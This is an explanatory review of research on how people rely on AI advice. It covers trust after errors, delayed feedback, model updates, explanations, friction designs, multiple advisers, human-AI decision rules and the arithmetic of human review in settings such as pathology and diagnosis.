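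Peters and Scharlau give opposite accounts of how reported trust changed after the advice got worse. In the abstract, they write that it rose, but in the results and conclusion, they write that it fell, as they had predicted. Their published estimates point to a rise if they coded the measurements as they describe. Either way, the ratings did not clearly change back when the advice improved.

About half the participants had read beforehand that they should stay cautious and that human intuition can help to spot an AI's errors. Peters and Scharlau conclude that this instruction made performance worse, but it made little difference. Advice raised d′ by 0.85 in the group that read the instruction and by 0.89 in the other, and the uncertainty ranges largely overlap. The instructed group gained slightly less from right advice and was not reliably better at resisting wrong advice. Both groups switched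 to right advice about 74% of the time and to wrong advice about 34% of the time.

Reliance can also recover when the first piece of advice is bad. In *Do People Recover from Algorithm Aversion?*, Leffrang, Bösch and Müller (2023) had 87 people in the UK forecast river levels ten times, with advice labelled as coming from an algorithm or an expert. Participants who followed the first piece of advice lost 30% of their tokens, but the other nine pieces were good. Participants saw the true level after each forecast.

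The researchers expected people to reduce their reliance on the algorithm more than on the expert after the first error, but found no sign of this. Between the second forecast and the tenth, the weight people gave the algorithm's advice rose by about 0.3 more than the weight they gave the expert's. With so few participants, the true difference could be anywhere from near zero to around 0.6.

A user who starts with one imagined success and one imagined failure, then counts each forecast as good or bad, would estimate either adviser's success rate at 33% after the first error and 82% by the tenth forecast. A sensible user's reliance should therefore recover, but the slower recovery for the expert is harder to explain.

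*Dynamics of Reliance on Algorithmic Advice* (Gill, Gillenkirch and colleagues, 2024) cites two earlier studies in which reliance fell faster after an algorithm's error than after a person's. Leffrang's participants may have been more forgiving because they saw the adviser's average error over the previous 34 periods with every forecast, which could have helped them recognise the bad one as an exception.

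### When outcomes arrive late or never

All of these recoveries took place within a single session. If a pathologist reads 50 slides a month with a program and the hospital learns each true diagnosis six months later, she will read 300 slides after a fault appears before any outcome can reveal it. The results she receives during those six months are for slides read before the fault.

Users never learn whether some advice was right, and which outcomes they see can depend on their own decisions. Neuroscience News' *Learning Bias, Not Distrust* describes a mathematical model by de Véricourt and Gurkan in which a doctor supervises a machine that recommends biopsies. She finds out whether the machine was right only if she goes ahead with the biopsy, so she can judge its accuracy only from those cases.

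In the earlier pathology example, 200 of 1,000 patients have cancer. The program is right on 80% of patients and the doctor on 60%, and their errors are independent. The program flags 320 patients, 160 of whom have cancer.

If the doctor biopsies only the patients she herself suspects have cancer, she will check 160 of the alarms and find 96 cancers. The alarms will seem to be right 60% of the time, when the true figure is 50%. The 160 alarms she dismisses include 64 patients with cancer. Following the program would have helped these patients most, but she won't find that out because she didn't biopsy them.

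If she instead biopsies exactly the patients the program flags, she has the opposite problem. Half the biopsies find no cancer, so a program that is right on 80% of patients seems to be right on only 50%. Her record leaves out the 640 healthy patients the program correctly cleared and the 40 whose cancers it missed.

De Véricourt and Gurkan show that a decision-maker who learns this way may never find out whether the machine is better than she is. She can keep overruling it regularly without ever deciding to ignore it, or wrongly conclude that it is better. An observer might attribute the overruling to distrust of machines, when the cause is missing information. The result comes from a model, not from observing doctors, who can also learn from published trials. Testing a random sample of the patients she would otherwise leave untested would remove the bias, but few people would agree to a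 biopsy for that reason.

Even complete feedback doesn't guarantee good learning. Gill and colleagues had people play repeated rounds of rock-paper-scissors with advice from an algorithm that looked for patterns in the opponent's play. Participants chose an option, saw the advice, and stayed or switched. They then saw the result of their choice and what the other choice would have brought.

Participants relied on the system less after early errors and more after early successes. Those who had rejected advice tended to reject it again, whether or not it had been right, while those who had accepted it took the outcome into account. The participants who rejected advice could see when they had been wrong to do so, so a lack of information can't explain why they kept rejecting it.

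### Updates that break a working habit

An update that raises a system's average accuracy can still do harm if it adds errors where users had learned to trust the system, a problem Bansal and colleagues drew attention to in 2019.

For example, a pathologist might use a program that is right on 95% of well-prepared slides and 50% of damaged ones, where a third of slides are damaged. She is right on 60% of both kinds and has learned to follow the program only on well-prepared slides, so together they are right on 83%. An update then makes the program 85% accurate on both kinds. Its overall accuracy rises from 80% to 85%, but if she still follows it only on well-prepared slides, their joint accuracy falls to 77%.

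She would do best to follow the new version on every slide, but she has no quick way to find this out. On 20 well-prepared slides, she should expect three errors instead of one. The old version would have made three or more errors in about one in 13 such sets, so she could easily attribute them to bad luck. On damaged slides, she has stopped paying attention to the program, so she may not notice that it has improved.

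An update that kept 95% accuracy on well-prepared slides and raised accuracy on damaged ones to 65% would also average 85%. It would do her no harm, even if she never heard about it. A developer who compares versions only by average accuracy can't tell these two updates apart. The developer could distinguish them by counting how many answers the old version got right and the new one gets wrong.

Chatbot users have a harder problem, because they use one system for many tasks and rarely know which tasks an update has affected. Developers may not know either. In the warmth experiment by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, described earlier, standard tests mostly missed the errors that extra training had added.

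## Designs meant to reduce misplaced reliance

A design that makes people reject more wrong advice can still leave them worse off if it also makes them reject more right advice. In the earlier example, when the pathologist and the program disagree, she accepts 24 of the program's 32 right answers and keeps 3 of her own 12. Suppose a new interface makes her more sceptical, and she keeps 6 of her right answers but accepts only 19 of the program's. Her over-reliance falls by a third, but she gets 25 of the disputed slides right instead of 27.

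If an AI is right 2.7 times as often as it is wrong when it disagrees with a user, a design that makes the user reject an extra 10% of the right advice must also make her reject at least an extra 27% of the wrong advice to break even. Researchers often choose cases so that the AI is wrong 40% or 50% of the time. This gives them more errors to study, but it makes scepticism look more useful than it would be with a more accurate AI. If they report results for right and wrong advice separately, readers can estimate the overall effect for such an AI.

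By this standard, several designs described earlier had mixed results, including confidence displays, accuracy figures, the self-assessment tutorial and the instruction to be sceptical. Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026) tested the warning "ChatGPT can make mistakes" on medical students in a randomised trial and found that it failed.

### Explanations

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested whether an AI's errors are easier to spot when it gives its reasons. It used three tasks, including the logic questions that Guo, Wu and colleagues reanalysed. Explanations did not improve on the AI's advice alone, and they made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong.

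In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022) proposed that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against what they gain by checking. In their experiments, explanations reduced over-reliance when the task was hard to do without them. Over-reliance rose when the explanations were harder to understand, and fell when participants could earn a bonus for doing the task well. They concluded that over-reliance is at least partly "a strategic choice".

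For example, finding a way through a maze may take minutes, but checking whether a route someone has drawn crosses a wall takes only seconds.

Suppose a program that reads pathology slides is wrong on one slide in five. A pathologist can catch 80% of its errors either by rereading each slide, which takes ten minutes, or by checking the program's explanation, which takes two. Each error she catches takes about an hour of rereading, or 12.5 minutes of checking explanations. If catching an error is worth half an hour of her time, she should check the explanations if she has them and otherwise accept the program's answers unchecked. If she could reread a slide in one minute, the explanations would save her no time.

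An easy check helps only if it can reveal the error. For example, a program might highlight the right cells but misclassify them, and a pathologist who checks only whether it highlighted a sensible area will miss the mistake.

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, tested explanations on both visual and verbal problems. In their first experiment, 27 students solved visual puzzles by choosing the panel that completed a pattern. They answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, then saw an explanation. Their accuracy rose from 37% to 50% when they saw the answer and was 49% after the explanation. Their confidence barely changed after the answer but rose after the explanation.

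In two further experiments, 100 students solved ten visual puzzles each and 80 others answered ten logic questions each. The AI was wrong on four of the ten problems. The table shows the main groups, each with 20 students.

| Task and support | Agreed with right AI answers | Corrected wrong AI answers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual: AI-written explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
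| Visual: probability of each option | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| Verbal: AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Verbal: AI-written explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Verbal: expert-written explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Verbal: probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

On the visual puzzles, students who saw probabilities corrected more than twice as many errors as those who saw explanations. But the differences in correction between the types of support narrowly missed statistical significance (p = .055). The explanations and probabilities also came from different models, so the wrong answers shown to one group may have been more tempting. Students who saw explanations accepted more of the right answers. If both groups kept behaving as they did but had a better AI, those who saw explanations would be more accurate overall once the AI was right more than about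 72% of the time.

On the logic questions, AI-written explanations gave the best results whether the AI was right or wrong. Students who saw them were the only group to beat the AI's accuracy of 60%. Cohen and colleagues suggest that people can compare a verbal explanation directly with a verbal argument, but to check a visual puzzle they have to translate the explanation back into shapes. This fits the idea that explanations help when they are easy to check.

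The experiments can't confirm this, because the model and the quality of its explanations also differed between the tasks. On the logic questions, the model often gave very high probabilities to wrong answers, so its probabilities were a poor guide.

### Who can use an explanation

Specialists may be better placed to check an AI's reasoning. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 American radiologists each diagnosed 20 cases, some with help from GPT-4. Those who saw its step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI. Those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation were 5 points more accurate than those without AI, but that difference could be due to chance.

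Part of the benefit may have come from better advice, since the model was right on 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and 75% when it did not. When the researchers looked only at cases where the model was right in every format or wrong in every format, step-by-step reasoning had no significant advantage.

Beginners may lack the knowledge to check an explanation and may instead treat it as further evidence. In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) gave 25 exam-style questions to 111 medical students who had not yet begun their main clinical training. According to Solan's news report *Study* (2026), students given no explanations scored 21%, those given correct explanations 23%, and those given plausible but misleading ones 9%. Both kinds of explanation raised confidence by about the same amount.

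In the misleading group, 70% of students' wrong answers were the option that the explanation promoted. These students therefore chose that option on about 64% of all questions, compared with 20% for students without explanations.

The trial shows that a false argument can mislead beginners, but not that it does more harm than a wrong answer alone, because the comparison group had no AI help. Students also followed misleading explanations readily but gained almost nothing from correct ones, which is odd because they presumably couldn't tell them apart. The correct explanations may have pointed less directly to an option.

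In *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence*, Ong, Sui and colleagues (2026) contrast the trial with a year-long survey of 372 senior medical students who used AI under supervision. Students who engaged more with AI later reported better AI literacy, which was linked to higher critical thinking scores. Ong and colleagues suggest that supervision and actively working through cases may explain the difference. But the survey relied on self-reports and did not test whether students caught more AI errors.

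Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, a study of skin diagnosis with nearly 800 participants, reports that explanations from a language model improved laypeople's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and reduced it by about 21% when the AI was wrong. If these are percentage points, explanations would help laypeople on average only if the AI was right more than about 62% of the time.

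Primary care doctors' accuracy held steady when the AI was wrong. Medical students deferred to its mistakes more than experienced doctors did. But even doctors deferred more when they saw the AI's suggestion before making their own judgment, especially if the suggestion came with an explanation.

### Friction

Some designs make it slightly harder to accept advice without thinking. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) calls these cognitive forcing functions and reports an experiment that tested three of them with 199 people. Participants had to answer before seeing the AI's recommendation, wait for it to appear, or click to see it.

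The forcing functions reduced over-reliance compared with showing explanations alone. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most. The designs also mainly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking, who may need the least help.

A drop in over-reliance does not show whether people still accept correct advice. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) measured responses to both flawed and sound AI work by planting errors in three of five AI-assisted writing tasks. Participants judged the AI's work less accurately on the tasks with errors, which means they overlooked errors more often than they found fault with sound work.

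Friction also takes time on every case, including the many where the advice is right. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) therefore tried to add it only when people were likely to need it. Participants answered science questions or, if they were doctors, diagnosed patients from written symptoms. They gave an initial answer, saw a simulated AI's answer and its confidence, and made a final decision. They then learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

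When doctors disagreed with the AI and their trust was high, they accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when their trust was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its right diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise. The researchers tried to counter both tendencies. When trust was below 5, the AI gave an explanation supporting its answer. When trust was above 8, it gave reasons why its answer might be wrong, or users had to wait ten seconds before making a final decision.

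Showing supporting explanations when trust was low reduced under-reliance by 13% to 31%, and showing counter-explanations when it was high reduced over-reliance by 10% to 23%. Final accuracy improved in both cases, so any increase in the opposite error did not cancel the gains. Always showing supporting explanations, however, made doctors less accurate.

A ten-second pause when users' trust was high also reduced over-reliance. When trust was low, a ten-second message that the AI was "thinking" did not help, perhaps because users had no advice to consider yet.

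In another experiment, participants answered science questions with a small language model from 2024, either with or without these explanations.

| When participants disagreed with the model | Without adjustment | Adjusted to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected right advice (low trust) | 65% | 44% |
| Accepted wrong advice (high trust) | 56% | 42% |
| Final accuracy (low or high trust) | 58% | 68% |

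These effects are large, but each condition had only 20 to 30 people. Users also had to wait 15 seconds after a supporting explanation appeared, and the wait may have contributed to the explanation's effect. The comparisons at low and high trust may not be entirely fair, because the explanations could affect users' later trust and so change which users were included in each comparison.

The rule may also depend on the AI and the user being about equally accurate. On the science questions, people working alone were right 67% of the time and the simulated AI was right 64% or 71% of the time, so neither very high nor very low trust was justified. If the AI were right 95% of the time, high trust would be sensible, and having the AI argue against its own answers could lower accuracy. Srinivasan and Thomason acknowledge that high trust may be less of a problem when the AI is much more accurate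 than the user.

Most products don't ask users to rate their trust after every answer, so the researchers tried to infer it from users' interactions with the AI. Their best estimate correlated at only about 0.5 with the trust users reported. They also recommend telling users that an assistant is adjusting to their trust, because the same technique could be used to manipulate them.

### Advice on request

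Letting users decide when to see advice gives them a chance to form their own view first, but users who are confidently wrong are unlikely to ask for it.

Showing AI advice only on request may also do little to protect people from wrong advice if asking is easy. In the film-question experiments described earlier, participants who could choose whether to see the AI's answer still asked for it on most questions. They were only slightly more accurate than participants in a separate experiment who saw it automatically.

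Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, studied the opposite arrangement, in which an AI acts unless someone stops it. In a trivia tournament, 23 experienced players formed teams with AI systems. In one type of round, an AI could answer for its team without permission, and a wrong answer could lose the team points. Teams could mute an AI for the rest of the game, usually after seeing how it had performed.

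The researchers estimate that eight of the nine teams scored more by muting their AIs than they would have by leaving them active. The ninth muted too readily and lost some right answers. Only 9% of the muting decisions came at the best possible moment, which teams could not have known in advance. These players quickly saw whether each AI was right, unlike many users of AI advice.

### Several advisers

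A second opinion is useful if the second adviser makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose three advisers are each right 70% of the time on yes-or-no questions, and their errors are independent. Their majority answer will be right 78% of the time, or 84% with five advisers. If they all make the same mistakes, the majority answer will still be right only 70% of the time, however many advisers there are.

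In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) gave participants in Japan one, three or five AI advisers, each 70% accurate. Participants predicted people's incomes, whether defendants would reoffend, or whether someone would want a second date. They answered first, then saw each adviser's answer with a short explanation.

Three advisers were better than one on two of the tasks. Average accuracy on the income task rose from 70.6% to 73.7%, and median accuracy on the dating task rose from 64% to 68%. Five advisers were no better than three. The advisers had learned from the same 500 examples, so they probably made many of the same errors.

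Agreement among the advisers strongly affected whether people switched answers. The table shows how often participants with three advisers switched to the majority's answer when it was right (RAIR) and kept their own right answer when the majority was wrong (RSR).

| Task | RAIR: all three agree | RAIR: two against one | RSR: all three agree | RSR: two against one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 90% | 46% | 21% | 60% |
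| Reoffending | 54% | 31% | 42% | 75% |
| Dating | 59% | 37% | 32% | 65% |

RAIR and RSR add up to roughly 1 in every case, so participants were about as likely to switch to a wrong majority as to a right one. Agreement made them switch more often without helping them recognise when the panel was wrong.

Tsuchiya and Baba describe this as over-reliance caused by pressure to conform, but it is also sensible to give more weight to a unanimous panel. If the advisers' errors were independent, a unanimous panel would be right 93% of the time and a two-to-one majority only 70%. Real panels are less accurate than this when advisers share errors, so users need some way to tell how much their advisers' errors overlap.

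Several advisers can also reinforce a user's own mistake. In another type of round in the trivia tournament, teams gave an answer, saw suggestions from two AIs and then gave a final answer. When a team was wrong and one of the AIs agreed with it, under-reliance rose to 64.5%. Explanations could help, since teams abandoned wrong answers 12% more often when an explanation cited specific clues from the question. But the researchers did not assign explanations at random, so the systems that cited clues may also have been better in other ways.

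### Two answers instead of one

A single AI can also offer more than one answer for the user to compare. Suppose its first choice is right on 40% of hard questions and its second on another 20%. A user who always takes the first will be right 40% of the time, and one who always recognises the right answer when it is offered will be right 60%. A user who chooses between them at random will be right only 30%.

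Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested people on the questions where GPT-5-mini, a 2025 model, was least confident. People answered 28.4% of these questions correctly without help and 38.3% when shown the model's two most likely answers, each with a brief explanation. The model alone answered 37.7% correctly.

Accuracy rose by 17.4 points on questions the AI got right and by 5.3 points on questions it got wrong, though the smaller rise could be chance. People tended to focus on the first answer and discount the second, even when the second was right. No group saw only the first answer, so the experiment can't show whether offering a second one was better than ordinary advice.

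Listing several possible answers may make the first one more persuasive. In the study by Spitzer and colleagues, some radiologists saw five possible diagnoses ranked by likelihood, a format doctors use to avoid settling on one too early. When the top diagnosis was wrong, they gave it as their own answer in 63% to 80% of cases. Radiologists who saw a single wrong diagnosis with little or no explanation did so in 25% to 31% of cases.

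The model's top diagnosis was wrong more often in the list format, and not always on the same cases, so the mistakes may have been harder to spot. Radiologists who saw the list were only 2.5 points more accurate than those without AI, a difference that could be due to chance.

### Combining judgments without giving advice

If people struggle to decide when to follow advice, a fixed rule can combine their answers with the AI's. For example, it can use the AI's answer when the AI is confident and the person's otherwise. Cohen and colleagues applied such a rule to the visual puzzles after the experiment. It would have been right 69.5% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the students who saw the probabilities. They have not yet tested it on new participants.

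The rule works only if the confidence score identifies the cases where people do better than the AI. Xu and colleagues tried similar rules on a wide range of questions and improved accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points over the AI alone (69.3% against 68.9%). People working alone were 19 points less accurate than the AI. People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of questions, and the AI's confidence did not reliably identify those questions.

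Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, propose a rule that needs no confidence scores. A person and an AI judge each case separately, and their answer stands if they agree. If they disagree, a second person decides without seeing the AI's answer. For yes-or-no questions, this gives the same answer as a majority vote among two people and the AI, but the second person judges only the cases on which the first two disagree.

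If each person is right with probability h, the AI is right with probability a, and their errors are independent, the rule is right with probability

h² + 2h(1 − h)a

The first term covers cases where both people are right. The second covers cases where only one person is right and the AI agrees with that person.

For pathologists who are right on 60% of slides and a program that is right on 80%, the rule gives 74.4% accuracy, which is below both the 75% the pathologists reach with advice and the program's own 80%. If the pathologists were right on 75% of slides, the rule would give 86%, better than either alone. With this program, the rule beats the program alone only if the pathologists are right on more than two-thirds of slides.

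The researchers tested the rule on ten existing data sets containing more than 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer, finding lesions during colonoscopies, spotting deepfakes and fake hotel reviews, judging news headlines and predicting rearrests. For each case, they matched the AI's answer with the answers of every possible pair of people who had worked without the AI.

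In all ten data sets, the rule was more accurate than giving people the AI's advice, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, with a pooled gain of 4.45 points. It was about 10 points more accurate when the AI was right and 12 points less accurate when the AI was wrong. The gains outweighed the losses because the AI was right 77% of the time.

The researchers also compared the rule with 16 versions of advice that included explanations. The rule was more accurate than 11 of them, about as accurate as two and less accurate than three. Those three all involved detecting fake hotel reviews, which people working alone did correctly only 51% of the time.

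The rule's gain came mainly from using the AI's answer more often when the AI and a person disagreed. People who received advice that contradicted them adopted it 34% of the time when it was right and resisted it 80% of the time when it was wrong. Under the rule, the second person sided with the AI 71% of the time when it was right and against it 47% of the time when it was wrong. The two percentages add up to 114% for advice and 118% for the rule, so the second person was only slightly better at telling right AI answers from wrong ones.

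In every 100 cases, there were about 21 disagreements in which the AI was right and 13 in which it was wrong. Based on the percentages above, people with advice would get about 18 of these 34 disagreements right. The rule would get about 21 right on average, the same as always accepting the AI's answer. The rule's advantage is that nobody has to know beforehand whether people or the AI are better at the task, which varied between data sets.

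### When a second person is impractical

The rule needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the data set. The people who received advice had no such help, so the comparison does not show whether the rule is the best use of the second person's time. A hospital could instead give doctors advice and ask a colleague to review the cases where the doctors overrule it.

The rule improved on AI advice when the second person had average or high ability, but did worse when that person was one of the weaker performers. Berger, Analytis and colleagues suggest saving senior experts for this role, since they would see only the disputed cases. A small clinic may have no such expert, and a doctor in an emergency may have no time to wait for one.

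The results also come from recombining old answers, so they don't show how people would behave under the rule. Someone who knows that a colleague will settle any disagreement may take less care. If the first person and the AI make the same mistake, nobody else sees the case. In the pathology example, this happens on 8 slides in 100.

Keeping the judgments separate also prevents people from using the AI's answer to reach a better one. In the trivia tournament, teams found the right answer in 5.5% of cases where neither they nor the AIs had it at first. The rule is least suited to chatbot conversations, because there may be no fixed set of answers to compare, and the user may be asking because she doesn't have an answer.

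## Human review of AI-assisted decisions

Many organisations require a person to check an AI's recommendation before acting on it. The reviewer may be a pathologist signing a diagnosis, an official approving a benefit claim or a programmer allowing a coding tool to run a command. To correct the AI's errors, the reviewer needs evidence that does not come from the AI, the skill to judge that evidence, enough time, and the authority to overrule the AI, all of which misplaced reliance can take away.

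A pathologist who examines the slide has her own evidence. If she reads only the program's summary, she can check whether the diagnosis follows from it, but not whether it omits a suspicious group of cells. Even when she works separately, her judgment may not be fully independent of the program's. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out that human and machine judgments may be correlated because both draw on the same literature, data or conventional assumptions.

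Reviewers who stop making judgments themselves may also lose the skill to make them. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that losing speed at mental arithmetic matters little because calculators are reliable, but language models are not yet reliable enough to make up for a loss of critical reasoning.

A manager who thinks the program is nearly perfect has little reason to allow ten minutes for checking each slide. If the pathologist thinks the same, she may not use the ten minutes even when she has them. Her authority to overrule the program can also be weaker than it appears. If the hospital requires a written justification when she overrules the program but not when she agrees, she has a reason to agree when in doubt.

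Under-reliance also causes errors. A reviewer who has plenty of time and authority but trusts the program too little will overturn correct recommendations.

### When errors are rare

Suppose an AI makes 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations and 20 are wrong. A reviewer corrects half of the wrong ones, which adds 10 right answers. She also overturns 3% of the 980 right ones, which removes about 29. Errors rise from 20 to about 39, so accuracy falls from 98% to about 96%.

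Let e be the AI's error rate, c the share of its wrong recommendations that the reviewer corrects, and f the share of its right recommendations that she overturns. Review changes accuracy by

ec − (1 − e)f

so it improves accuracy only if

c / f > (1 − e) / e

In the example, the right-hand side is 98/2, or 49. The reviewer would have to overturn wrong recommendations at 49 times the rate at which she overturns right ones, but she overturns them at only about 17 times that rate. To reach 49 while still correcting half of the errors, she could overturn only about 1% of the right recommendations.

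If the AI is wrong 20% of the time, the required ratio is only 4, and the same reviewer would raise accuracy from 80% to about 88%. A review procedure that raised accuracy with an old system can therefore lower it with a better one.

This means more than half of her overrides have to be right. In the example, only 10 of about 39 are. An organisation that eventually learns the right answers can check in its own records how many overrides were right.

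In the lung pathology trial described at the start, the program alone was right in 97.7% of readings, and the pathologists who saw its predictions were right in 91.7%. They reached the right diagnosis in 22% of the readings where the program was wrong, but the totals imply that they also gave a wrong diagnosis in 6.7% of the readings where it was right. The program helped them a great deal, but they would have done better by accepting every prediction. They could not have known this beforehand, and a program that does so well in one trial may do worse at another hospital.

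### When some errors do more harm

Accuracy counts every error equally, but a reviewer who lowers it can still do more good than harm. Suppose all 1,000 recommendations are to treat a patient's tissue as benign, and 20 of the patients have cancer. The reviewer finds 10 of the cancers and sends about 29 healthy patients for an unnecessary second biopsy. If a missed cancer does H times as much harm as an unnecessary biopsy, review is worthwhile when

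H > (1 − e)f / (ec)

which here is about 2.9. Most patients would presumably accept three unnecessary biopsies for each cancer found, so the review is justified although it doubles the number of errors.

Accuracy figures can also understate the harm that review does. Suppose, with the same numbers, that the AI recommends paying 1,000 benefit claims, 20 of which are invalid. The reviewer stops 10 invalid payments and about 29 valid ones. If each valid payment was someone's rent, the state has saved a little money but left about 29 people without their rent money.

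At six minutes per case, the reviewer also spends 100 hours to correct 10 errors. She could do better by reviewing only the cases where the AI is most likely to be wrong. If she used the AI's confidence scores to select 100 cases containing 15 of the 20 errors, she would correct seven or eight errors and overturn two or three right recommendations. Accuracy would rise to about 98.5%, and the review would take 10 hours.

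### Seeing the recommendation first

A reviewer who knows what the AI recommended may catch fewer of its errors. In the experiments that Liu reanalysed, misleading advice cut accuracy by 17 percentage points in art and 7 in dermatology. If they had been reviewing the AI, participants would have caught about half of its errors by working alone, but only 34% in art and 44% in dermatology after seeing its answers.

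The advice may still have helped participants overall. Those in the art experiment lost an average of 0.86 right answers over the five misleading cases, which a gain of 4.5 percentage points in accuracy on the other 19 would have offset. In dermatology, a gain of about two points would have been enough. When an AI is rarely wrong, the losses caused by its errors have less effect on average accuracy, but human review is meant to catch those errors.

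A test for choosing good reviewers needs to include cases where the AI is right as well as cases where it is wrong. In the art experiment, the participants who did best on the misleading cases tended to do worse when the AI was right (a correlation of −0.42). This suggests that an organisation that tests reviewers only with planted errors could choose people who are worse at handling correct advice.

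### Comparing people and AI with the better of the two

Most experiments compare people who have AI help with people who don't. An organisation deciding whether to require review also needs to know how well the AI would do alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It expressed each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores, with a small correction for sample size.

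People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, 95% CI −0.39 to −0.07). On a test with a standard deviation of 10 points, this would be a loss of just over two points. The second comparison is slightly unfair to the combination, because if people and the AI are equally good, one will still score higher by chance, and the researchers use that higher score as the baseline.

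The average covers very different results. People and AI together did better than either alone when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task may also be better at deciding when to trust it.

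They illustrate this with an experiment that used the same design for several tasks.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Switching to the AI's answer at random gives, on average, an accuracy between the person's own and the AI's. The participants who classified birds must therefore have been selective about when they switched. Because switching at random in 78% of disagreements would also give 69% accuracy on the hotel reviews, the participants who judged those may not have been selective.

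But the general pattern can arise without better judgment. Suppose a person adopts 40% of the AI's right advice when she is wrong and 10% of its wrong advice when she is right. If she is right 80% of the time, the AI is right 60% of the time and their errors are independent, she will reach 81.6%, better than either alone. If the two accuracies are reversed, the same habits give 71.6%, well below the AI's 80%, because she mostly keeps her own answers even though the AI is right more often.

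The type of task also mattered. People and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone when people chose between fixed options, as most reviewers do (g = −0.27). When people created something, such as a text or image, the estimated effect of combining them was positive (g = 0.19) but not clearly different from zero.

The losses persisted in an update to the meta-analysis that covers only experiments with generative AI (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, in *AutoAnalysis*). AI agents found the studies and extracted the results, and by late October 2026 the update included 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35, 95% CI −0.52 to −0.18). Earlier evidence had given some reason to hope that the losses would disappear as AI improved. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that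 the original meta-analysis found no overall effect in either direction when restricted to studies from 2022 and 2023.

Only 171 of the 1,955 results included the AI's performance on its own, so there is much less evidence about losses than the total suggests. The ranges for the old and new estimates overlap, so the loss may not have grown. Vaccaro and colleagues checked just 30 papers themselves at each stage, which they describe as a sanity check. Still, two almost separate sets of studies, covering different kinds of AI, both found a loss.

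Preliminary comparisons suggest that people and AI tend to get better results when they do different parts of a task than when both do all of it. Few review procedures divide work this way. A hospital could, for example, have an AI program count cells while the pathologist considers the patient's history, instead of asking her to repeat the count.

Reviewers may also need to learn from their mistakes. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reanalysed the 74 papers in the first meta-analysis and found that most of the experiments didn't tell participants whether they had been right. Those that did had somewhat better results. When participants saw AI explanations and learned the outcomes, people and AI together tended to outperform either alone. If they saw explanations but not outcomes, the two together tended to do worse than the better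 one alone. These comparisons are between studies that also differed in many other ways.

*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) reports that working with AI improves people's scores by 16 to 24 percentage points. It defines synergy as improvement over people working alone, which the meta-analyses also found, so the results don't conflict. The gains persisted even with an AI weaker than the typical person. They also persisted on questions the AI could not answer alone, so copying the AI can't explain those gains. The people who did best alone were not always the best with AI, so an organisation's strongest experts may not be its best reviewers.

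### Doctors and diagnostic AI

Recent trials mostly show that language models help doctors, but they don't show that doctors improve on the model's own answers. In Everett's trial, doctors with a model's help did better than doctors without it. The same was true in Spitzer's trial when the model showed its step-by-step reasoning. Both results compare doctors with other doctors. To find out whether a doctor should be able to overrule the model, a hospital would have to compare the doctors' final answers with the model's.

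AI can now be much more accurate than doctors at diagnosis. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced a study in which its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time, while physicians with reference materials were right 36% of the time. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

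The study tested the system and the physicians separately, so it can't show how well they would do together. If their errors on the hard cases were independent, only the system would be right on 53% of cases, and only the physician on 6%. A physician who always recognised the right answer when either of them had it would reach 89%. But to improve on the system, she would have to be about nine times as likely to keep her own diagnosis when only she was right as when only the system was.

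Physicians do not usually diagnose such cases alone, and specialists would presumably do better than generalists. *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the simulation did not establish patient outcomes and that a hospital study is planned. In a hospital, someone must also examine the patient and notice what the system never asked about. A physician may contribute more by supplying this evidence than by judging the system's conclusion.

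### What people do with chatbots and coding agents

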